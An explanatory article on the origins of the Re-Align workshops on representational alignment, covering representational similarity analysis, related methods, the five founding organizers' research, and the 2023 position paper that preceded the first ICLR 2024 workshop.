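# How the Re-Align workshops on representational alignment began, and who organized them

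## What representational alignment is and why three fields study it

Re-Align is a series of workshops for researchers who compare the internal representations of brains, minds and AI models. The first took place on 11 May 2024 in Vienna, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading annual machine-learning conference. Its founders, listed as organizers on the workshop's ICLR page (2024), were Ilia Sucholutsky of Princeton University, Lukas Muttenthaler of TU Berlin, Erin Grant of University College London, Katherine Hermann of Google DeepMind and Jascha Achterberg of the University of Cambridge.

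### Representation and alignment

A representation is the internal pattern a system uses to encode something it perceives or processes. When a monkey looks at a photograph of a dog, neurons in its visual cortex fire at particular rates, and the list of those rates is a representation of the photograph. In an artificial neural network, the list contains activations, the values that the network's units compute from the picture. A person's mental encoding of the dog is also a representation, but nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists have to infer it from the person's behavior.

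*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a position paper that all five organizers signed, defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The word "alignment" has two other common uses, and the three are easy to confuse.

Behavioral alignment is the extent to which two systems give the same responses, even if they produce them differently. Two pupils who both answer 56 to "seven times eight" are behaviorally aligned on that question even if one remembers the answer and the other adds up eight sevens. Value alignment is the extent to which an AI system's goals and choices fit human values, and it is what people in AI safety usually mean by "alignment". A program that sorts photographs might encode animals much as people do without having anything people would call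 values.

High alignment in one sense does not guarantee it in another. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which models that were better at recognizing objects often agreed less with human similarity judgments. One of the open questions the organizers put to contributors to the 2024 ICLR workshop was how representational alignment relates to behavioral and value alignment.

### How representational similarity analysis works

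Two representations are hard to compare directly because we can't tell which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, let alone to which unit in a network. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) argue that an exact neuron-to-neuron match cannot exist even within one species, because individuals have different numbers of neurons.

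Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his co-workers set out a way around this in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which gave the method its name. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares relations between items instead of the activity patterns themselves. A researcher presents the same set of items to both systems and records their responses. For each system separately, she then computes how similar the responses are for every pair of items. With *n* items, this produces a list of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 values per system. Researchers usually arrange the list in a square table, called a representational similarity matrix, or a dissimilarity matrix if it records differences. Finally, she correlates the two lists. Because both lists refer to the same pairs of items, she doesn't have to match neurons with units. With human subjects, she can also skip the brain recording and ask people how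 similar the items are.

This invented example has three items (a dog, a wolf and a car), which make three pairs. A similarity of 1 would mean "identical".

| Pair (invented data) | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| dog–car | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| wolf–car | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses each number's distance from its column's average. People's average is 0.4, so their distances are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Model A's average is about 0.43, and its distances are about +0.37, −0.23 and −0.13. Multiplying the paired distances and adding the products gives 0.28. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, about 0.2802, gives a correlation of about 0.999. The same arithmetic for model B gives −0.10 divided by about 0.231, or −0.43. By this measure, model A is very well aligned with people and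 model B is not, mainly because model B treats the dog and the car as the most similar pair.

Model A's score means that its similarities rise and fall with people's, nearly in a straight line, but the numbers themselves can differ. Correlation ignores their overall level and spread, so a model with similarities of 0.59, 0.51 and 0.52 would score a perfect 1, even though its similarity between a dog and a car is almost as high as between a dog and a wolf. Many studies correlate only the ranks, which tests whether both systems put the pairs in the same order. By that measure, model A scores 1 and model B scores −0.5. A real study needs far more than three pairs, because a model that ordered three at random would match people's order one time in six.

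A high score also doesn't show why two systems agree. If the dog and the wolf both stood on grass in the photographs, a model that responded only to green backgrounds could score as well as model A.

A low score does not prove that two systems do different things. Model B could still name all three items correctly if its patterns for dog and car differ enough for a later stage of the network to separate them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes this mathematically for deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network whose layers only multiply and add. In some of the solutions available to such a network, the task fixes the similarity matrix, so RSA scores stay steady. In others the matrix can vary freely, and the scores fluctuate unpredictably even between networks that compute the same function. RSA is therefore a dependable guide to shared function only where something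 fixes the representation, and a researcher cannot tell from the score alone whether anything does.

Machine-learning researchers also often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similar two sets of network activations are when the same inputs produce both. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) credits CKA to Simon Kornblith and colleagues in 2019. Like RSA, it doesn't require matching individual units. Researchers still disagree about which measure to trust for which purpose.

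### Cognitive science: working back from judgments

Psychologists came to the question first, through philosophy. John Locke considered whether anyone could find out if two people have the same experience of a color. Muttenthaler and colleagues trace present-day research on whether people of different cultures, or children and adults, represent the world in the same way back to that puzzle. Researchers can't observe these representations directly, so one of their main tools is the similarity judgment, in which they ask people how alike two things are, for many pairs of things.

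Psychologists turn such judgments into a representation using multidimensional scaling, which places every item as a point in a space so that items people judge similar lie close together. Shepard, then at Bell Laboratories, described a computer program for doing this in *The analysis of proximities* (1962). The program needed only numbers that consistently rose or fell with the distances between points, even if the exact relation was unknown. In effect, the order of the pairs from most to least similar was enough. Order can suffice because there are usually many more pairs than coordinates to determine. Twenty items make 190 pairs, while a flat map of twenty points has only forty coordinates.

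In 1970, Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed the idea that underlies RSA, a second-order isomorphism in which the relations among representations mirror the relations among the things they stand for. The encoding of a square, for example, should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a star. *Renewing the respect for similarity*, a later article on the psychology of similarity, describes the alternative, first-order isomorphism, in which a representation resembles its object, so that the encoding of a square is somehow square. The article objects that this only postpones the problem, since the mind would then have to make sense of the inner copy.

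A recent study, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, applies the idea to seeing and reading. The researchers collected similarity judgments of photographs of natural scenes and, separately, of sentences describing those scenes. The two sets of judgments matched closely. The sentence judgments also predicted the brain responses of a different group of people who looked at the photographs. This held when the people judging the sentences had not yet seen the photographs, so their memory of the photographs can't explain it. The result is decent evidence that pictures and sentences lead people to a similar structure of concepts.

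The systems compared can also be whole languages. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a 2020 study that compared 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages. It found that words for numbers and family relations aligned best across languages, while words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less well.

### Neuroscience: comparing recordings that do not match

Neuroscientists had plenty of internal patterns to look at, but the patterns came in incompatible forms. Electrodes in an animal's brain record single cells, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual tool for humans, measures changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Representational similarity analysis* proposed dissimilarity matrices as a common format for brain recordings, behavior and computational models, which three branches of the field studied without an easy way to check their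 results against one another.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues gave an early demonstration by comparing how the brains of monkeys and humans responded to the same 92 photographs of objects. The monkey data came from 674 neurons in two animals, and the human data came from fMRI scans of four people, with 316 voxels chosen in each scan. Both came from the inferior temporal cortex, which handles the later stages of object vision. For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of photographs, the researchers calculated dissimilarity within each species as one minus the correlation between the two activity patterns. Monkey and human dissimilarities correlated at 0.49 across those pairs, far above the correlations the researchers got when they shuffled the photograph labels.

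The correlation does not come only from both brains separating living from non-living things, because it also appears within each category, at 0.51 among living things and 0.20 among non-living things. It vanished among human faces alone, but there were only twelve of those photographs, so the test had little power to detect a correlation. The species agreed least on an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two images that the human participants had described as ambiguous. The overall correlation of 0.49 means that each species' dissimilarities account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's. Some of the rest is noise in the recordings, and some may be a real difference between the species.

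Five years later, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) applied the method to people's judgments of similarity, the kind of data psychologists had used. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared these judgments with activity in the human inferior temporal cortex. People tended to judge objects as similar when the objects produced similar activity patterns there, and the region explained the judgments better than early visual cortex or any of the computational models tested.

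### Machine learning: comparing networks and copying them

Machine-learning researchers had engineering reasons to care about representational alignment. It is useful to know whether two networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting values, learn the same representations. If they do, they may also fail on the same inputs. Engineers who combine several networks hope that the errors will cancel out, so they sometimes try to reduce alignment between the networks.

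The other reason was cost. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a small "student" network to imitate a large and expensive "teacher". In the best-known form, from 2015, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "car" (invented numbers again). These probabilities indicate that a dog is more like a wolf than like a car, which the label "dog" alone does not. Strictly, this is training for behavioral alignment, because the student copies only outputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues also describe variants from 2019 in which the student has to match the geometry of the teacher's representations, or the teacher's similarities between pairs of inputs. A neuroscientist doing RSA would compute those similarities too, but to test a hypothesis rather than to train a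 network.

Researchers have since compared AI models with people and animals. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used RSA to compare vision networks with human fMRI data, recordings from macaque monkeys and human similarity judgments. The result was that very coarse training goals can be enough to produce human-like representations. For the comparison with brain regions, the researchers chose each network's best layer on one set of images and reported its score on another. Reporting the highest score from the same images used to choose the layer will overstate the alignment, because a network has many layers and some layer is bound to score well by chance.

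### One idea under several names

By the early 2020s, researchers in three fields were asking whether two systems encode the world alike, often using much the same mathematics but different terms. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the idea under the names latent space alignment, conceptual alignment, systems alignment, representational similarity and model alignment, while researchers working on distillation used it without any such name. Techniques also crossed between fields without a shared label. In 2023, machine-learning researchers published a method for aligning image representations with text representations. According to the position paper, the method is essentially linear regression, which neuroscientists already used to map one representation space onto another.

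On the page for the first ICLR workshop, the founding organizers wrote that the machine-learning, neuroscience and cognitive science communities "currently lack a shared framework for conveying insights across methodologies and disciplines".

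## The five founding organizers and the research they brought

The five founding organizers came to representational alignment from different research backgrounds. Sucholutsky came from statistics and Muttenthaler from psychology, and both had compared vision models with people. Grant and Hermann studied how neural networks come to represent what they learn, and Achterberg built neural networks with some of the brain's physical limits.

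### Ilia Sucholutsky: learning from few examples

Much of Sucholutsky's early work was about scarce data. He finished a PhD in statistics at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 2021, according to his CV. One of his papers from that year was on "less than one"-shot learning, in which a model learns more categories than it has examples. He then spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher in computer science at Princeton, working with Thomas Griffiths, who belongs to both the psychology and computer science departments.

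Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether a model benefits from representing the world as people do. Earlier results conflicted, since many models with low alignment classified images very well. They start from a teaching game in which the teacher sees a new object and the student does not. The teacher can only answer questions of the form "is the new object closer to A than to B?", where both players already know A and B. Each answer is one bit, which the student uses to narrow down where the new object belongs in its own representation. Ordinary labels also fit this scheme. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* that the label "tiger" amounts to a set of such bits: the picture is closer to tigers than to zebras, closer to tigers than to horses,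 and so on.

If the two players have different representations, some of the answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. Call the share of wrong answers ε. The game then becomes a standard problem in information theory, a noisy channel that flips each bit with probability ε. Such a channel carries

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

useful bits per bit sent, so the student needs at least 1/C times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. With 10 percent of answers flipped, that is about 1.9 times as many, and with 30 percent it is about 8.4 times. At 50 percent the answers carry no information at all. Above 50 percent they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them, and at 90 percent the factor is back to 1.9. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which very high and very low alignment both help a model learn from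 few examples and middling alignment hurts.

To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured the alignment of 491 vision models against more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They then gave each model between 1 and 80 labeled examples per category from a set of photographs and measured how well it classified the rest. The most aligned models did best, but the least aligned ones tended to beat those in the middle. The pattern was similar when the models had to recognize familiar objects in paintings, toys and statues. By one of the alignment measures, the five most aligned models got 62 percent of these right, the five closest to the average got 39 percent and the five least aligned got 51 percent. Alignment predicted about 20 percent of the variation in learning from a single example. The relationship was weaker for photographs of clothing and weaker still for handwritten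 digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

The test supports the theory less directly than the matching shapes suggest. The theorem puts the bottom of the U at 50 percent agreement, roughly where two unrelated representations would fall. In the statistical test, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each model's distance from the average of the 491 models, wherever that average lay, so a model with low alignment in this sample may not be one whose answers the student could benefit from reversing. The study was also correlational. They controlled for each model's accuracy on its original task, but did not change any model's alignment to see what would happen.

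Sucholutsky left Princeton in 2024 for New York University and joined Purdue University in August 2026. His profile at CERIAS, Purdue's information-security research center, describes him as an assistant professor of computer science who leads the AI Thought Partner Lab, where he studies how AI systems can think with people rather than for them.

### Lukas Muttenthaler: making vision models judge similarity as people do

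Muttenthaler's research changed the models' representational alignment. According to his website, he earned a degree in cognitive psychology in Vienna and a master's in IT and cognition in Copenhagen, held a research post at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, and then began a PhD in machine learning at TU Berlin. At the time of the first workshop, he was still a doctoral student and was also a student researcher at Google DeepMind.

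His main tool was the odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and choose the one that fits least well, which also shows the two they find most alike. A researcher can apply the task to a network by finding the two pictures with the most similar representations and counting the third as the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many networks with 1.46 million human choices, which other researchers had collected for pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing would score 33 percent, and the best possible score was about 67 percent because people often disagree with one another.

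Networks that were better at classifying images were hardly more human-like, with a correlation of just 0.099 between the two. A network's training data and training goal mattered, but its size and architecture made almost no difference. Networks trained on images with captions, or on very large and varied collections, came closest to people after the researchers adjusted the networks' representations.

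This adjustment was a linear transformation, a single matrix that stretches, rotates and mixes the dimensions of the network's representation. To learn the matrix, the researchers turned similarities into probabilities. In the invented example from the previous section, model A has similarities of 0.8 for dog and wolf, 0.2 for dog and car, and 0.3 for wolf and car. Raising *e* to the power of each gives about 2.23, 1.22 and 1.35. The first is 46 percent of the total, and this is the model's probability that dog and wolf are the closest pair, which leaves the car as the odd one out. Training then changed the matrix to make the pairs that people chose more probable.

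After this step, the best group of networks agreed with people on 60 to 61.5 percent of choices for pictures that the training had not included. The same matrix also improved agreement with two other sets of judgments, which people had made by arranging pictures on a screen. Much of the human structure was therefore already in the networks, but raw similarity scores did not reveal it. Some of it remained hard to recover, particularly for sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. The networks in this group reached similar scores even though they had learned from anywhere between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more data alone would close the gap.

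The next question was whether making a representation more human-like makes it useful. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that this depends on the method. A "naive" transformation, which aimed almost entirely at matching human judgments, damaged the network's finer distinctions, and only 12 percent of images kept the same nearest neighbor. The team then added a penalty for disturbing the similarities between images that had been close together. With this version, called gLocal, 76 percent of images kept the same nearest neighbor. The table shows the results for one version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

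| CLIP's representation | Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | Average accuracy after five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% |
| Naive transformation | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| gLocal transformation | 60.1% | 69.9% |

The two transformations in the last two rows matched people equally well on this task, but one lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points and the other raised it by two. That is hard to reconcile with the view that high alignment is enough for learning from few examples, which Sucholutsky and Griffiths had suggested is often true. A likely reason is that the judgments came from randomly chosen triplets, which mostly test broad distinctions such as animal versus vehicle. A network can get those right and still lose the differences between breeds of dog. gLocal also did not consistently help networks trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection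 of labeled photographs.

In November 2025, after Muttenthaler had finished his PhD, *Nature* published a larger attempt, *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). A large network retrained on only a few thousand pictures would memorize them, so the team fitted a "teacher" network to human choices and used it to produce artificial choices for many more pictures. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that this produced millions of odd-one-out decisions about a million images. The team then used these decisions to retrain other networks.

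Retraining increased the networks' agreement with people most on broad distinctions, from 36–57 percent to 66–69 percent. The networks could exceed the 62 percent at which people agreed with one another because they were trained to match the majority answer, which averages out individual quirks. Retraining also improved learning from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. This is better evidence that human-like structure can help a model learn than the 2023 correlations were, because the researchers altered the structure themselves. It doesn't test whether the least human-like models also learn well, which was the other half of the U-shaped pattern.

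Muttenthaler did his doctorate at BIFOLD, an institute in Berlin, and received it in April 2025. According to BIFOLD's *Researcher Spotlight* (2026), he is now a senior research scientist at the company Aignostics and a part-time researcher at TU Munich.

### Erin Grant: the same function with different representations

Grant studies learning in minds and machines. She spent time at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind during her PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, which she finished in 2022. In 2024 she was a senior research fellow at University College London (UCL), with positions at two neuroscience centers. She later moved to NYU and then to Canada, where she is now an assistant professor of psychology and computing science at the University of Alberta, according to her staff profile, *Erin Grant*.

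Grant's most direct contribution to the subject came after the first workshop. One question on Re-Align's page for that workshop, *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2024), was whether alignment can tell us if AI systems use the same strategies as people. Grant published a partial answer with Lukas Braun and Andrew Saxe in *Not all solutions are created equal*, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper's warning about RSA scores is based on simple algebra.

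A two-layer linear network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*₁, which gives its internal representation *W*₁*x*, and then by a second matrix *W*₂, which gives its output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because *Q*⁻¹ and *Q* cancel, but the internal representation becomes *QW*₁*x*.

Suppose a network has two internal units and represents a dog as (1, 1), a wolf as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 1). The paper measures similarity by multiplying two patterns unit by unit and adding the products, so the dog has a similarity of 1 to both the wolf and the car. If the first layer triples the first unit and the second layer divides it by three, the network's output stays the same. But the dog is now (3, 1) and the wolf (3, 0), so their similarity rises to 9, while the similarity between the dog and the car stays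 at 1. A researcher who saw only the internal units might conclude that the rescaled network had learned that dogs resemble wolves.

Braun, Grant and Saxe showed how far this freedom goes by arranging a network's representations into the outline of an elephant while it still performed its task perfectly. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they arranged the patterns for 1,024 images into two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before. The problem also affects another common method, using regression to predict one system's activity from another's. In the team's simulations, how well this worked depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

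To explain why brains and networks so often look alike, the researchers checked which practical demands would force a network to adopt a representation that reflects its task. In linear networks, tolerating noise in the connections does, but performing well on new data or tolerating noisy inputs does not. A high alignment score may therefore mean that two systems have both settled on a robust way of doing something, which we couldn't tell from their shared function alone.

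The result limits what a similarity score can prove, but it does not show that most such scores are misleading. The full proofs cover only two-layer linear networks, and they establish which solutions exist, not which ones training will find. Ordinary training may well lead to the solutions whose similarities are determined by the task. The team initialized the nonlinear digit network with small random weights, and its representation was task-specific until they deliberately rearranged it.

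### Katherine Hermann: which features a network picks up

Hermann, who was at Google DeepMind in 2024, studied an earlier step, namely which properties of an image a network represents at all. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith examined a well-known difference between people and the vision networks of that period. Given a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a network that relies on texture will answer "elephant", while people tend to go by shape. Muttenthaler and his co-authors later cited the study among several that reduced reliance on texture through data augmentation, which means altering the training images, for instance by distorting them.

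In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Andrew Lampinen then asked more broadly how datasets, architectures and training affect a network's representations. Their follow-up with Stephanie Chan, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found the biases named in its title using artificial pictures of objects that could have any of ten colors, ten textures and ten shapes. Such pictures let researchers control each feature separately, which photographs rarely allow. These biases can affect alignment scores. If a network represents color more strongly than shape, its pairwise similarities will mostly reflect color, even if it can report both features equally well.

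Hermann also worked on shortcuts, features that let a network get its training examples right without learning what its designers intended. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two reasons a network might use a feature: predictivity, how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability, roughly how easily the network can pick the feature up. If an animal's shape correctly distinguished cows from camels in 98 percent of photographs and the color of the ground did so in 90 percent, a network guided only by predictivity would use shape. Hermann and her co-authors found, in theory and in experiments, that networks can instead favor a less predictive feature because it is more available. In photographs, the size, color and level of detail of the background all affected how readily models used the shortcut.

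The problem persisted as vision models improved. In 2025, Lampinen and Greff described testing vision models on images of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the models picked the cat because they gave more weight to superficial features such as background color and texture. Retraining the models on human-like choices reduced such errors. The version of the position paper published in October 2025 still lists Hermann at Google DeepMind.

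### Jascha Achterberg: networks with the limits of a brain

Achterberg brought research on how a brain's physical limits affect its representations. His affiliation had changed from Cambridge to Oxford by October 2025, when Muttenthaler and colleagues published the final position paper. They noted in it that Achterberg had done part of the work as an intern at Intel Labs.

A brain has to fit inside a skull, and long nerve fibers use energy and take up space. Artificial networks usually have no such limits. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023), Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues added a similar constraint to recurrent networks, whose units feed activity back to one another and can therefore hold information over time. They gave each unit a position in a three-dimensional space and penalized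 long connections more than short ones while the network learned a simple inference task.

The networks developed several features that neuroscientists also find in primate cortex. Their units formed tightly connected groups, with short routes between the groups, and many units responded to a mixture of the task's variables instead of just one. Because these features emerged together, the researchers argued that a few basic pressures could account for many of them. In Grant's linear networks, tolerance of noisy connections narrowed the choice of representation, and limits on wiring may have a similar effect in a brain. If so, two systems could perform the same task but represent it differently because only one of them has to limit its wiring.

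### Fields and earlier ties

Together the founders covered all three fields, though machine learning had the largest share. Muttenthaler and Hermann worked mainly on vision networks, and Muttenthaler took his methods from psychology. Sucholutsky combined computer science with cognitive science, Grant worked across all three, and Achterberg's work was closest to neuroscience.

Some of the organizers had already worked together. Hermann co-authored Muttenthaler's 2023 paper on similarity judgments and, according to the acknowledgments of his 2022 study, commented on that study's manuscript. In their January 2023 paper, Sucholutsky and Griffiths thanked Muttenthaler for "excellent discussions that helped shape some of the ideas".

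The organizers also had colleagues in common. Kornblith, who had studied texture with Hermann, advised Muttenthaler during a year-long collaboration between TU Berlin and Google Brain. Lampinen, another of Hermann's co-authors, helped supervise Muttenthaler's doctorate. Griffiths connects Sucholutsky with Grant, whose website lists a 2024 article she wrote with Griffiths and two others, though they may have written it after the workshop. Grant had also worked at Google Brain and DeepMind as a student, but both are so large that this is weak evidence that she knew Hermann or Muttenthaler from there.

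Achterberg's only documented tie to the other four before May 2024 is the October 2023 position paper. Sucholutsky's CV also lists a preprint with Achterberg on using neuroscience methods to interpret neural networks, but it is from August 2024, three months after the workshop.

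## The meetings and the paper of 2023 that led to the workshop

The five founding organizers and 25 other researchers posted the position paper on 18 October 2023, almost seven months before the workshop. Sucholutsky's CV lists three meetings on related subjects that he helped organize in 2023.

### Three meetings

One of the events that led to the workshop was a session at a meeting called Neuromonster, where Sucholutsky had won a prize for the best talk by a junior researcher in 2022. The session was titled "Representational Alignment", which makes it the closest known forerunner of Re-Align.

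Another was a session on human cognition at the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Sucholutsky also gave a talk there, "How and why to study representational alignment". He also helped organize a workshop on large language models at CogSci, the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference. The conference took place in late July, according to the society's *CogSci 2023 Conference Program* (2023).

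The CV names no co-organizers, so it isn't clear whether the other founders took part in any of these meetings. A detailed account of the CHAI discussions is unlikely to surface, because attendees were asked not to attribute what they heard without permission, though they could say whom they had met, according to the attendee guide, CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2023). The meetings show that Sucholutsky was already bringing people together around the subject in 2023, but not that the plan for an ICLR workshop came out of any of them.

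### How thirty authors came together

The position paper's acknowledgments list funders and two researchers, Mike Mozer and Alex Williams, who commented on an earlier draft, but don't cover how the group formed.

The 2023 version has thirty authors, of whom ten gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation and five gave Princeton. Half of the group therefore came from the institutions of the two first authors, Muttenthaler and Sucholutsky. According to his CV, Sucholutsky had also published by then with at least seven of the others, including Katherine Collins and Adrian Weller at Cambridge, where Achterberg worked, and Bradley Love at UCL, where Grant worked. Achterberg and Grant may have joined the group through these colleagues, but this is only a guess, since people at the same university often don't know each other.

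The authors called the text a "working paper" and invited readers to send suggestions for later versions.

### The argument about duplicated work

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study the same thing but learn too little from one another, so researchers in one field spend time rediscovering what another already knows. They think this is partly because the fields have no standard language for describing their studies. RSA had spread widely, but it doesn't cover all the work on representational alignment, and some disciplines use it more than others.

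The evidence for duplication is weak. The clearest case is the image-and-text method that amounts to the linear regression neuroscientists already used. But linear regression is so common that the method's inventors hardly needed neuroscience to find it, and the example doesn't show that anyone wasted much time.

The position paper also describes a parallel between a psychological experiment and a kind of image generator. In the experiment, called serial reproduction, people reproduce something from memory, such as a melody or the position of a dot, and the reproductions drift toward what people expect. The image generators, called diffusion models, start with random noise and remove it step by step to make a picture. In 2023 Raja Marjieh, Sucholutsky and others showed that the two processes are mathematically similar. Researchers can learn from this similarity, but the experiment and the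 image generator have different purposes, so neither would have made the other unnecessary.

The many names for representational alignment are better evidence that the fields were hard to search than that they repeated one another's work. RSA is also a partial counterexample, because machine-learning researchers adopted it from neuroscience before the fields had a common vocabulary. The claim that the lack of a shared language is partly to blame later became slightly more cautious. The 2023 paper introduces it with "believe", and Muttenthaler and colleagues' revision of November 2024 uses "suggest".

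### Five components and three aims

The proposed remedy is a framework that breaks every study of representational alignment into five components. The data are the items the researchers present, and the systems are whatever they compare. The measurements are what they record from each system, and the embeddings are the representations they construct from those measurements. The alignment function scores how well the embeddings agree.

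Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which Kriegeskorte and his co-workers compared monkey and human brains. The table lists that study alongside another of their examples, a 2019 method for training a student network to imitate a teacher.

| Component | Monkeys and humans | Teacher and student networks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Photographs of objects | Pairs of images, one in color and one recording depth |
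| Systems | A monkey and a person | A trained network for color images and a network that is learning to process depth images |
| Measurements | Electrode recordings and fMRI scans of the inferior temporal cortex | Activations from each network |
| Embeddings | A matrix of dissimilarities for each species | The activations, unchanged |
| Alignment function | The correlation between the two matrices | A score from an extra network that learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones |

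The framework also has a mathematical form. Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the items and *f*(*s*) the internal state of system A when it processes item *s*. The measurements *X* and the embedding *V* are then

*X* = μ(*f*(*s*₁), …, *f*(*s*ₙ)) and *V* = φ(*X*),

where μ stands for the measuring procedure and φ for the construction of the embedding. The same steps produce an embedding *W* for system B, and the alignment function δ turns the two into a single number, δ(*V*, *W*). In the monkey study, *f* covers all the neurons in a monkey's brain, but μ keeps only the responses of the neurons that the electrodes reached. The function φ turns those responses into the matrix of dissimilarities.

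The alignment function doesn't have to be symmetric. A researcher who measures how well a network's activations predict a brain region's activity might get a different score when predicting in the other direction.

Distinguishing systems from measurements is useful when two studies disagree. If monkeys and humans had scored close to zero, the two species could have encoded objects differently, but the low score could also have come from differences in what fMRI and electrodes record, or from a poor choice of photographs or dissimilarity measure. Researchers who describe a study in these terms have to state each of those choices, so readers from other fields can more easily find the one that matters.

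Muttenthaler and colleagues then sort research by three aims:

- Measuring means finding out how well two systems agree, as in the monkey study. The researchers compute the score and leave both systems alone.
- Bridging means bringing two sets of representations into a shared space. Brains differ in shape, so neuroscientists lose information if they average people's scans by matching up the anatomy. They can instead learn a transformation for each person that makes the patterns comparable. In the notation above, they usually adjust φ until the score improves.
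- Increasing means making the systems themselves more alike, usually by changing *f*. Training a student network to imitate a teacher is one example. Another is a 2022 study that trained networks to predict people's fMRI responses. Networks trained on high-level visual regions also came to classify images and judge similarity more as people do.

The line between bridging and increasing alignment is less clear than the notation suggests. Muttenthaler's matrix transformations adjusted φ and left the vision networks unchanged, but the position paper classes these transformations as increasing alignment. According to a footnote in the November 2024 revision, even RSA, the standard tool for measuring alignment, could count as bridging, because it puts incompatible recordings into a common form.

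### Would a shared language be enough?

Common terms should make it easier to find related work and to see why two results differ, but they can't settle which of the researchers' choices are right. The position paper describes a study of BERT, a language model, in which certain neurons appeared to encode song titles when researchers used one dataset and the dates of historical events when they used another. Two laboratories could describe their work in the same terms and still reach these different conclusions, and the framework would only help them see that they should look at the data.

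Broad terms also leave a lot unspecified. Later versions of the paper have a section on specifying a similarity measure unambiguously. Nathan Cloos and Christopher Cueva, MIT researchers who joined as authors after the first version, worked with a colleague on a software collection that standardizes such measures and proposes rules for naming them. Their work suggests that readers can't always tell from a name such as "RSA" or "CKA" which calculation someone did.

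A vocabulary doesn't help a neuroscientist who never sees the machine-learning papers. A workshop addresses that problem more directly by bringing the researchers together, and the organizers also planned to use it to improve the paper.

### How the paper and the workshop fed each other

Re-Align's call for participation described the paper as a reference for the discussions and named expanding it with insights from the workshop as "a concrete goal". Sucholutsky probably set up the call, since it was an online form created with a Princeton account and he was the only founder at Princeton. Four of the five invited speakers listed on the workshop's ICLR page had also co-written the paper.

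The November 2024 revision cites at least three papers presented at the workshop. One is about how well different measures of alignment agree with one another, and another is about what happens to similarity scores when the inputs come from a shifted distribution. In the third, Cloos, Cueva and colleagues found that a high similarity score between a model and brain recordings does not guarantee that the model encodes the information needed for a task in the way the brain data do. CKA was especially prone to giving high scores without this match.

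That last paper changed the advice on choosing a measure. The 2023 version recommended using several because each has its own strengths and weaknesses. The revision adds that different measures often lead to different conclusions about the same two systems, and cites Cloos and colleagues as evidence. This is a stronger reason to use several, because it means a result from one measure may not hold up under another.

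The revision had 33 authors, three of them new. Two were Cloos and Cueva, who most likely joined because of their workshop paper. The third was Kriegeskorte, whose work on RSA the paper had relied on from the start. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final 81-page version, with the same 33 authors, in October 2025.

The text also had influences besides the workshop. In the final acknowledgments, Muttenthaler and colleagues thank Rose Cao, Todd Gureckis and members of Gureckis's laboratory for comments, and they cite research that appeared well after the workshop. They also now called the text a "Perspective" instead of a working paper, and put a longer review of earlier research before the framework.

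### The link to value alignment

The organizers connected representational alignment to AI safety from the beginning, though safety was not their main stated motive. In the call for participation, they gave the lack of a shared framework as the reason for the workshop and raised value alignment in one of six discussion questions.

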